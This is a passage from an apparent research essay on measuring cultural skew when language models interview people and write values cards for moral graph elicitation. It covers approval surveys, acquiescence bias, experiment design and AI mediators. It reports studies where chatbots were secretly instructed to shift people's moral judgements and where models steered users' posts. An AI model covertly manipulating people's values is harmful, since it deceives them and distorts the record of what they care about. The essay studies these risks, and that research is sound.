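Collecting real stories would require a further interview question, such as "Did you ever care about something else here, and what changed?", because the interview asks people what they pay attention to, not how their values changed. The stories could still be skewed. A model would probably select and shorten them, people tend to describe their own changes as improvements, and a country with more participants would supply more stories. A team could ask for stories in every country, keep the teller's words as far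 as privacy allows, and have local people write a story for any important move that nobody has described.

Participants should also be able to propose upgrades. After approving their cards, they could say in a sentence whether any value would be wiser than theirs, and whether they once lived by a less wise one. The team could add these suggestions to the model's, record the source of each, and let participants suggest a different name for the context. The team could also have a second model propose upgrades for the same cards, since an upgrade that only one model proposes may depend on that model's idea of progress.

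For every pair on the ballot, the software should write stories in both directions, with similar lengths and equally sympathetic characters, and show each voter one at random. The team should draw an arrow only if clearly more people accept one direction than the other. A smaller group could see the two cards without a story, to show how much the story changes the vote. Their answers should serve only as a comparison, because they may partly reflect which value people like better, which is the problem the stories were meant to solve. The ballot should keep the four answers from the 2023 account, because "a loss of wisdom" and "a separate concern" mean different things for the graph.

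Telling a 20-point difference between the two directions from chance requires roughly 45 voters in each, or 90 per pair, by the usual standard of two standard errors. At that rate, the trial's 1,500 votes would have covered about 16 pairs instead of 100 arrows. In a run across several countries, each country needs its own 90 votes per pair, since pooled results can't show that a majority in one country rejects what a majority in another accepts. A team with a fixed budget should therefore put fewer upgrades on the ballot, starting with those that could change which value comes first.

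## What participants' approval shows

Participants in the MGE trial overwhelmingly approved of the values the procedure recorded for them. Their approval is the best reply to the worry that a language model distorts people's values, because participants presumably know their own values better than any outside critic.

### The questions behind the figures

Klingefjord and colleagues and the Meaning Alignment Institute report these results:

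| Share of participants | What they did or judged |
|---|---|
| 97% | Reached a values card |
| 95% | Said a merged card represented them well |
| 89.1% | Felt well represented by the process |
| 89% | Thought their value had a fair place in the graph |
| 75.2% | Gained respect for other participants |
| 71% | Said the process clarified their thinking |

The 97% figure measures completion, not approval. The abortion participant, who accepted her card only for fellow Christians, reached a card too.

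The 95% figure covers people whose card the software had merged into an earlier one, so they were judging a card GPT-4 wrote after someone else's interview. Either the merging worked well, or people readily accept a card that is roughly right.

Klingefjord and colleagues got the 89.1% figure by counting answers of 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 as agreement. The survey question that best matches the figure is "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" It covers the upgrades people voted for as well as their own cards, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the cards alone.

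The paper gives three different accounts of what the 89% figure measures. Its abstract says that participants thought the final graph was fair. Its main text says that each participant saw three cards (their own, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise) and judged whether their value's position was fair. An appendix says that people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Participants could think their value's position was fair without preferring the winning value to their own, and they could not judge a graph of 85 values from three cards.

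The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. This favours the method, because Republicans should have been less satisfied if GPT-4 had pushed the record noticeably towards liberal values, as Kirgis's findings might suggest.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies on Polis, each with 300 people representative of the US. MGE scored higher on every relevant question. A general tendency to agree with survey questions should have raised both methods' scores, so it doesn't easily explain the gap. But Polis users get no interview and no card about themselves, and people may rate a process highly because they get individual attention.

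### The argument from endorsement

The case for trusting the record runs as follows:

1. People can recognise their own values when they read them.
2. Participants could edit or refuse a card that got them wrong.
3. They approved their cards.
4. So the cards are faithful.

The first premise holds for large errors. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a friendly chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4 with no instructions about values. The participants were in their twenties, came from the researchers' extended networks and together named 15 cultural identities. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire on the 19 values in Schwartz's theory.

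In a two-hour interview, each participant rated unlabelled answers to questions such as "What does love mean to you?" on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Answers that a model wrote from the participant's own chats averaged 4.83 on the personal questions, and answers designed to express the opposite outlook averaged 2.27. People can therefore tell answers that resemble their own outlook from answers that express the opposite.

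Participants were less decisive about vague portraits. Answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, and some participants said they had given middling scores because an answer was "nice" or general enough to fit any value. In the Barnum effect, a stronger version of this, people accept a vague, flattering description as an accurate account of themselves. A card about wise mentors or personal growth is flattering and general, so many people could recognise themselves in it.

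The second premise, that participants could edit or refuse, was only partly true. About four in five saw only somebody else's card, so they could say it fitted them badly but couldn't compare it with their own. Those who saw their own card could ask for changes, but the email experiment described earlier suggests that people change little in a draft.

People can approve of a model's account of them when it is the only one they see, but prefer one based on their own answers when they see both. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that a map of topics and feelings that a model had drawn from their chats was accurate. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their questionnaire answers and five preferred the one a model had inferred from their chats. The map and the charts are different things, so these numbers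 aren't strictly comparable.

The model's chart was also only moderately accurate. When the model filled in the questionnaire as each person would, it matched their answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. On a six-point scale, two random answers would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition, and errors in that direction are the most worrying for a cross-national project.

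The participants' own answers weren't a perfect standard either. One of the five who preferred the model's chart had misread some questions, and another thought that Koreans like herself tend to pick the middle of a scale.

### Agreeing out of politeness

The third premise is that participants' approval reflects real agreement. Some of it may instead reflect acquiescence, or agreement bias, which is the tendency to endorse a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is about 10%. Subtracting ten points from the trial's 89.1% leaves about 79%, so agreement bias of this size can't account for the American result.

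The tendency to agree could distort comparisons between countries even more, because people agree more readily in some countries than in others. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) describes a study of 26 countries in which agreement rose with collectivism and with power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found a stronger tendency to agree in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which draws on 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, found that the tendency on agree–disagree scales was strongest among people who see themselves as similar to others.

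There is less evidence from Africa. *The way we remember and report*, an experiment on eyewitness memory, compared Western Europeans with people from sub-Saharan Africa. The African participants tended to score higher throughout a questionnaire on cultural outlook, even on a form of individualism, and were less likely to say that they were guessing or unsure. The researchers suspect that these participants favoured agreement and harmony in conversation. The African participants may also simply have been more confident.

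Let *t* be the share of participants whom the record truly represents, and *a* the share of the others who approve anyway. Then

approval = *t* + (1 − *t*)*a*

If a card truly represents 80% of participants in one country and half of the rest approve out of politeness, approval is 90%. If it represents only 60% in another country and three-quarters of the rest approve out of politeness, approval is also 90%. A team that relied on approval would conclude that the interviewer worked equally well in both countries.

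Politeness may also complicate the comparison between Republicans and Democrats. *Acquiescence response styles*, a study of almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries, found that conservatism and education partly explained why some people agree more readily than others in the same country. If American conservatives also agree more readily, Republicans' higher approval is weaker evidence that the interviewer treated them fairly.

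People might be less polite to a machine. When Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers, only people talking to the AI skipped questions. Research on older survey methods gives little guidance. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites one study that found no difference in agreement between mail, telephone and face-to-face surveys, and others that found more agreement by telephone.

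A team can reduce the problem by asking participants to choose between options instead of approving a single card. It could show each participant her own opening words, the model's card and a card from a stranger's interview, and ask which comes closest to what she cares about. It could also ask half the participants whether the card captures what matters to them, and the other half whether it misses something important. If most people in a country say yes to whichever question they get, their approval is weak evidence that the cards capture their values.

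### Small errors in the same direction

Even sincere approval doesn't show that the cards are faithful, because most people would accept a card that is close enough. Suppose every parent on the earlier scale from discipline to curiosity accepts any card within two points of her real position. If a model moves every card one point towards curiosity, all the parents will approve, but the country's average will be wrong by one point.

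Errors in random directions would cancel out over hundreds of people, but a cultural lean pushes most records the same way. So even if each participant approves their own record, the overall skew can be as large as the error people will tolerate in a single record, and still go unnoticed.

Edelman and colleagues raise a related doubt about methods that collect values as free text. They write that a user may be satisfied because the method elicited their values successfully or because it subtly manipulated them, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They think a structured format such as the values card helps because it separates values from slogans. It may, but the format doesn't show whether the card's content came from the participant or the model, so the same doubt applies to approval of values cards.

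### What a persuasive chatbot can do

Participants' approval would also mislead if the conversation had changed their values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether chatbots can cause such changes in 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong and on average 23 years old. Participants rated eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scene, they talked with a chatbot in Chinese for five minutes, then rated it again. For four scenes, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk, for example about cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenes once more.

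| Chatbot's aim | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Straight after the chat, the shifts were 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) towards strictness and 0.74 towards leniency. At the follow-up they were 2.27 and 1.04, though the abstract gives 2.07 as the highest value. A combined measure of movement in the chatbot's intended direction gave much smaller effects, 0.18 at first and 0.41 later. The later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones, so the data support a lasting shift better than a growing one, although Teng and colleagues stress that the effects grew over time.

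One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. This drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence, because it would cancel out in the small-talk average, which mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out the drift as the explanation.

These results don't apply directly to MGE, whose interviewer had no instruction to change anyone's mind. They also don't rule out that the interviewer influenced participants, because nobody in the experiment discussed a moral question with a neutral chatbot. The stable ratings after small talk show only that talking about pets didn't change moral judgements. The upgrade stories are closer to the persuasive condition, because the prompt told GPT-4 to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Participants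 read these stories before they answered the follow-up questions, including the one about fairness.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence, although these ratings are only indirect evidence of that. Participants' approval of an interviewer is therefore weak evidence about whether it influenced them.

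A model's output can also change someone's account of himself, even when it isn't meant to. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues had rated living in a secure and stable country as 5 out of 6. The model, answering for him, gave it 2 and explained in his voice that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's output. A values card works similarly, since the model writes a fluent account of someone, who is then asked whether it is right.

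### Putting a value into words

MGE's defenders have a deeper reply, which accepts that the interview may change people. It comes from Charles Taylor, who believes that human beings are self-interpreting, so a person's understanding of herself is part of who she is (Abbey, *Charles Taylor*).

*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces Charles Taylor's central concept, strong evaluation, to a 1976 essay that he later revised as "What is Human Agency?". In strong evaluation, a person judges whether her desires are worthy, instead of only weighing how strong they are. Taylor argues that people often have only a vague sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words changes it. A woman who has always thought she obeys her father out of fear may come to call her motive gratitude. If that word is right, she will now treat him differently.

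On this view, it makes little sense to expect a card to match the value a person held before the interview, since that value may not have been fully formed. A change in what someone says can be a clarification, and the 71% who said the process clarified their thinking may have been describing this.

But Taylor holds that when people put their sense of what matters into words, they can express it faithfully or distort it. His argument also makes the choice of interviewer more important, because if words help to form a value, whoever supplies the words helps to form it too. When a participant talks about her pastor and the model replies with "wise mentors", she may start to think of her own life in those terms.

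In *Precis of Sources of the Self*, Taylor (1994) writes that people's understanding of their own agency varies over history and is closely connected to their understanding of their moral and spiritual situation. If people's understanding of their agency also varies between societies today, a model that uses the language of personal growth everywhere could clarify one person's values but teach another person a new way of seeing herself, and both might sincerely approve the result.

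### Telling clarification from drift

Edelman and colleagues distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on further reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. An approval survey at the end of a 15-minute session can't show which of the two occurred, but a team could look for several signs afterwards.

The most obvious test is whether the participant still endorses her card later, away from the model. Two or three weeks after the interview, the team could ask her to write down what matters in the scenario, and only then show her the card. If she goes back to her pastor's authority and never mentions mentors, the card probably recorded a passing effect of the conversation. If she still talks about mentors, that rules out a momentary effect but not manipulation, because the persuasive chatbot's effects in Hong Kong also lasted two weeks.

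So the team should also tell the participant how the card was made. They could show her the opening answer, the questions and the card together, and explain that the interviewer was supposed to look for reasons behind rules. A change she endorses knowing this is more credible than one that depended on her not noticing. In the study by Yun and colleagues, seeing the model's evidence helped some people reject its conclusions. One laughed when he saw that the model had cited his cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. They recommend showing people such evidence along with the model's uncertainty and reasons against its reading.

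She should also be able to say what her first answer got wrong or left out, since MGE's own idea of wisdom is that a better value corrects an error or omission in the earlier one. Another of Yun and colleagues' participants had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. She thought the model had a point, because she cared about nature but did little for it. She could name the distinction behind the disagreement, whereas the man who changed his mind about national security relied only on a plausible sentence. But the lower score would still be wrong if the record is meant to show what she cares about.

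A participant who normally makes important decisions with her family should be free to discuss the card with them at home before endorsing it. Asking her to decide alone would impose one culture's idea of an authentic choice. Relatives can also pressure her, so the team should record her private answer before that discussion and note any change afterward.

The direction of change across many people is also informative. If the interviews only clarified what people already cared about, some should move towards duty and others towards self-expression. A steady movement towards personal choice in every country would suggest drift. Defenders of the method could reply that people are converging on a wiser value, and approval figures could not settle that dispute. Researchers would need to have interviewers with different leanings work with similar participants, and see whether people still move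 the same way.

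## Testing an elicitation for cultural skew

Because skew is relative to another mediator, a test for it has to change the mediator and keep everything else the same. A team can do part of this with interviews it already has, but the rest needs new participants, human interviewers and a second country.

### Tests on existing interviews

Card writing is the easiest step to test. The team takes perhaps 100 transcripts from each country and has three or four models write a card from each, in both the interview's language and English. Each model should write every card several times, because a difference between two models means little if two runs of the same model differ as much. People from the participants' community then score each card from 1 (duty and community) to 5 (individual choice). Others from that community use the same scale to score what the participant said, without seeing the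 interviewer's questions. The card's score minus the transcript's score is the shift the model introduced.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, ran a similar test on social media posts. They had nine models draft or improve posts from human-written texts on 13 contested topics, instructing them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers (programs that sort texts) then scored the original and new versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from all five families shifted the texts in consistent directions. When Google's gemma-3-12b-it improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism.

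These shifts correlated only loosely (0.41) with the models' own stated opinions. The models' stated opinion of atheism was positive, but they tended to move people's posts against it. So a team can't use a model's answers to a values survey to predict how it will distort other people's values.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a deliberate bias. When they added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the shifts changed in the expected directions, and a sufficiently conservative viewpoint reversed the lean in favour of abortion. A team testing values cards should do the same by telling one model to favour duty. If the raters' scores don't change, the test is too weak to detect an accidental lean either.

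The team can also use the scores to estimate the weight *w*, which survey studies leave unknown. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' theoretical model, the AI moves each opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, as in the earlier formula *r* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* *d*. If the team plots card scores against transcript scores, the slope of the line is 1 − *w*, and *d* is the score at which the card and the transcript match. Suppose transcripts that score 2 produce cards that average 3, and transcripts that score 4 produce cards that average 4. The slope is then 0.5, so *w* is 0.5 and *d* is 4. Errors in scoring the transcripts flatten the line and exaggerate *w*, so several people should score each transcript.

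The team can test the merging step without new participants, but it needs the original cards. Because the order in which cards arrive affects which ones survive, the team reruns the merging a few hundred times in random order and records how often each value remains. A value that survives in 98% of the runs is safe to report, but the survival of one that remains in only 40% depends on arrival order. The team should also count how many participants in each country end up with a card from another country, and repeat the test with a different model making the final decision.

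To test the upgrades, the team first asks the model repeatedly to propose moves and counts how many go from duty towards personal choice and how many the other way. It then generates every upgrade in both directions, because people may accept either direction. Only the vote on the reversed stories requires new participants.

Old transcripts don't include what another interviewer would have asked, but the team can test single questions by giving the model the same opening answer several times, changing only a detail that reveals the country, and comparing the follow-up questions. Wan and colleagues offer a simple measure, the gap between the share of outsider-sounding scripts for one country and the average share for the others. For GPT-4o, the share was 6.5% for the United States and an average of 58.2% for the other nine countries, a gap of nearly 52 points.

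### An experiment with new participants

To find out how much the interview and the card writing each contribute to the skew, the team needs an experiment that varies both. In each country, it randomly assigns participants to an interview with the model or with a trained local person. After the interview, each participant writes a card in the usual format before seeing any other version. The model then writes a card from the same transcript. This gives four kinds of card, two from each interview.

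Guven and colleagues show how to keep human and AI interviews comparable. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and general instructions and used the same chat window. They worked in parallel within each time slot, so that differences between students who came on different days would not be mistaken for differences between interviewers. The human interviewers sat out of sight in the next room. Participants knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the researchers could not rule out that this affected the answers. A values experiment will have the same problem, since it would be hard to justify deceiving participants about whether the interviewer is human.

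The raters should come from the participants' community and not know which arm a card came from. Hiding the labels may not be enough, because a model's prose is often easy to recognise. Having another model rewrite all the cards in one style would bring back the skew being tested for, so it is better to limit everyone to a few short policies and correct the spelling by hand. At the end, the raters should guess who wrote each card, and the team must report it if they guess well.

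Raters also need practice and a check on their agreement. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities scored AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. They first spent a week on 20 practice stories and then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the main task still ranged from 0.81 among Hausa raters in northern Nigeria to 0.33 among Xichangana raters in Mozambique.

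An agreement statistic can be low even when raters mostly agree, if their scores vary little. The Xichangana raters, for instance, gave nearly all the stories low scores. In the interviews by Guven and colleagues, two coders gave the same score for relevance 93% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.37 because almost every answer got a 5. The team should therefore also publish the plain percentage of matching scores.

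### A worked example

Suppose that a team runs the experiment in country X and gets these average scores (all the figures are invented):

| Interviewer | Participant writes the card | Model writes the card |
|---|---|---|
| Trained local person | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Model | 2.7 | 3.4 |

With people doing both jobs, the record stands at 2.4, on the side of duty and community. With the model doing both, it stands at 3.4, on the side of individual choice. The shift of 1.0 has three parts:

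- Interviewer: 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3
- Card writer: 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5
- The two together: 3.4 − 2.7 − 2.9 + 2.4 = 0.2

The last part exists because the model shifts the card by 0.5 when it works from an interview conducted by a local person and by 0.7 when it works from one it conducted itself. Perhaps the model's interviews contain fewer local details, which leaves it more to fill in. The team should start with the card writing, which accounts for the largest share of the skew and is easier to change than the interviewer.

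Suppose the same experiment in the United States gives 3.4 with people doing both jobs and 3.6 with the model doing both, a shift of 0.2. The excess shift in X is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Without the American figures, the team could not tell how much of the shift in X is cultural. Models might write more about individual choice than people do in every country, for instance because a card describes what to do for a single user. Comparing the two countries removes any effect common to both. It also removes a constant difference between the two groups of raters, such as Americans scoring every card a little lower, but not a difference in how widely they spread their scores. To check for a difference in spread, both groups should score some of the same translated cards.

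The excess shift should always be reported with each country's own shift. If the model moved both countries by 1.0, the excess would be zero, but both records would still be badly skewed. The scores also show flattening, since the gap between the countries is 1.0 when people do the work and 0.2 when the model does. To find out which step causes the excess, the team needs all four American averages, not just the two end points.

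An excess shift does not prove that the model treats people in X differently. The earlier formula reproduces both countries' results exactly with a weight *w* of 0.8 and a default *d* of 3.65. A model that pulled everyone equally hard towards 3.65 would move people in X much further, because they start further away. A third country could test this explanation. If its people stand at 4.5 with human mediators, the formula predicts a model record of about 3.8, a shift *towards* duty.

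### Reporting uncertainty

Every one of these figures needs an interval. Assume that the scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 1 and that each interviewer group has *n* = 100 people. The end points come from different people, so the standard error of a country's shift is √(2/*n*), or 0.14. The excess shift compares four independent averages, and its standard error is √(4/*n*), or 0.20. With a margin of two standard errors on each side, the results are:

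| Quantity | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in X | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Shift in the US | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Excess shift in X | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| The two together, in X | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

The team can say with some confidence that the model skews the record more in X than in the US, but not whether the model's two roles reinforce each other. The last interval assumes that the two cards from each participant correlate at 0.5. Under that assumption, the team would need about 200 people per interviewer group to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero. If each person supplied only one card, it would need about 400 people for each of the four kinds of card.

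Human interviewers add uncertainty that these intervals ignore, because people who spoke with the same interviewer tend to give similar answers. If each interviewer sees *m* people and their answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With two interviewers, 50 people each and a *ρ* of 0.05, 100 interviews give about as much information as 29 independent ones. With ten interviewers and ten people each, they would give as much as about 69.

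The team should choose its main comparison before it starts, as Sakai and colleagues did when they preregistered their hypotheses about Japanese and American emails. Testing several countries, scales and models soon produces dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. The analysis should include everyone assigned to an arm, even those who drop out, since people in one country may drop out more often than people in another. If the team finds "no significant skew", it should also report the largest skew the data could have missed, which is about half a point in the invented American sample.

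### Choosing the comparison

The score of 2.4 reflects what people in X told a trained local person and then wrote down themselves, so it can't be treated as the truth about them. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared interviews by people and by AI, and found that human interviewers were better at noticing cultural and emotional nuance, but participants were franker with the AI on sensitive subjects such as academic integrity. A woman in X who doubts that she owes her parents obedience might keep quiet about it in front of someone from her own town. In that case the human record leans too far towards duty, and part of the 0.3 gap comes from people being franker with the AI.

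*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for interviewing pupils, cites research suggesting that what students report can also depend on which culture they think the interviewer comes from. It suggests using interviewers from more than one background. A values experiment could usefully add a group interviewed by a human outsider who speaks the language well. If the outsider's records also averaged 2.7, the shift would probably come from talking to an outsider, not from talking to a model. The team could also ask some people to write a card without an interview, though those cards would contain more of the rules and slogans that the interview is meant to get past.

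Another team could reasonably choose a different comparison and get a different number, so a result should always name its comparison, as in "the model's record is 1.0 higher than the record that trained local interviewers and the participants produced."

### What one scale hides

A single scale from duty to choice can miss large changes. If "guidance from my pastor" becomes "support from my neighbours", the score may stay at 2 even though the card no longer refers to faith or authority. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the advice that scored so high for autonomy was slightly below the midpoint for family orientation, at 2.77, and near the middle for deference to authority, at 3.15. A single score would have hidden these differences. Raters of values cards should score family, authority and religion separately. To catch flattening, the team should also report the spread of scores within each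 country.

Some faults can't be rated on a scale. In group discussions, Ochieng and colleagues' raters identified eight kinds of fault in stories. One is substitution, where a detail from another community replaces the right one, as when *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa people. Another is omission, where a story has no errors but also no details particular to the community. A Xhosa rater called one such text "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Raters of values cards could mark the same two faults, and omission is the more likely one from a model that prefers general words.

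### Why a model should not do the scoring

Model judges would make this testing much cheaper, but they may have the same cultural skew they are meant to detect. Ochieng and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5, the same scoring guide as their human raters. For stories about the Luo in western Kenya, the models' scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.82 to 0.89. For the Xhosa stories, none of the correlations was reliably above zero. The Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. Two models scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points lower than the human raters did.

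An error of the same size on every card would cancel out in the experiment, which uses only differences within a country, but other errors would not. *JuICE* (2026) cites research showing that model judges often give middling scores in languages with little training text. If a judge halved every card's distance from 3 in the language of country X but scored English cards correctly, it would turn 2.4 into 2.7 and 3.4 into 3.2. The shift in X would then fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and the excess from 0.8 to 0.3, which would hide most of the skew.

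Adding more model judges doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators. In *Jury Duty* (2026), models rated culturally ambiguous images, and their average rating was similar to that of American raters. High agreement between models may therefore mean only that they share a leaning.

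It would be better to train a small model on the local raters' scores. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that its small judge model was more reliable than ready-made models, whose scores had only a limited correlation with human scores. The team would still have to check such a judge separately for each community.

### The AI mediator of Tessler and colleagues

The closest real comparison between a model and human mediators concerns group discussion, not individual values. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system returned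 the winner of a simulated election based on those rankings. The members then criticised the statement, and the machine revised it.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters also thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result does not show that the machine would beat professionals.

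Tessler and colleagues then looked for bias in the mediator. They used embeddings to place every text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposition. On this measure, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and slightly more (0.36) in the revised ones.

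The researchers ran a further check on a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, who discussed nine questions. On five of these, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for easier asylum from 39% to 51%. The machine might have pushed people that way, though support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, which doesn't suggest a simple liberal lean. The researchers found no significant relationship between how far a group's statements leaned towards "agree" and how far the group moved towards it (*b* = 0.11, standard error 0.07, *P* = 0.152).

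They conclude that bias in the model did not cause the shifts. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the estimate is positive and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 0.25. The test also depends on differences between groups, so a correlation would have detected little if the model had been equally biased in every group.

The study doesn't settle the cultural question because all 5,734 participants lived in the UK. Its data are equivalent to those from a single country in the worked example, so they can't show an excess shift. The questions concerned British policy, and the researchers had trained the system on earlier British participants' ratings, so it should work best in Britain. Tessler and colleagues write that they have no reason to think their results depend on anything distinctive about the UK, but they did not test this.

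A more cautious follow-up essay on the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), warns that a model trained on a very homogeneous group may predict other people's preferences less accurately, and calls for targeted tests across subgroups. It also proposes showing participants the rankings the machine predicts for them, so they can correct the machine.

### Newer tests

Later studies cover separate parts of the experiment. Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers directly, but only in English and among students at one university. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) had models mediate disputes between US-based participants. It warns that a model with a Western outlook could make disputes between cultures worse, and that the same outlook could distort the models' emotion labels, which the study relied on.

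Sakai and colleagues come closest to making the comparison between countries. Bilingual and native speakers checked their scenarios, and their analysis included a term for whether a draft affected Japanese and American writers differently, which corresponds to the excess shift. The term was clearly different from zero (1.50, standard error 0.35). But they studied politeness in emails, not values. None of these studies varies the interviewer in more than one country, so the figures in the worked example can't yet be replaced with real ones.

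### A checklist for reading an elicitation report

- How many people took part in each country and language, and how many dropped out in each?
- Which model, in which version, did each step, and was it the same everywhere?
- Is there a human comparison? Without one, the authors cannot measure skew, however many participants approved of their cards.
- Do the authors give the shift for every country, including their own, with an interval?
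- Who scored the cards? If a model did, look for its agreement with local people in each language, not an overall figure.
- Can a reader trace a participant from her own words to the card that represents her in the final graph?
- Did voters see the important upgrades in both directions, and do the authors give the votes by country?
- Do the authors report the spread of values within each country as well as the average?
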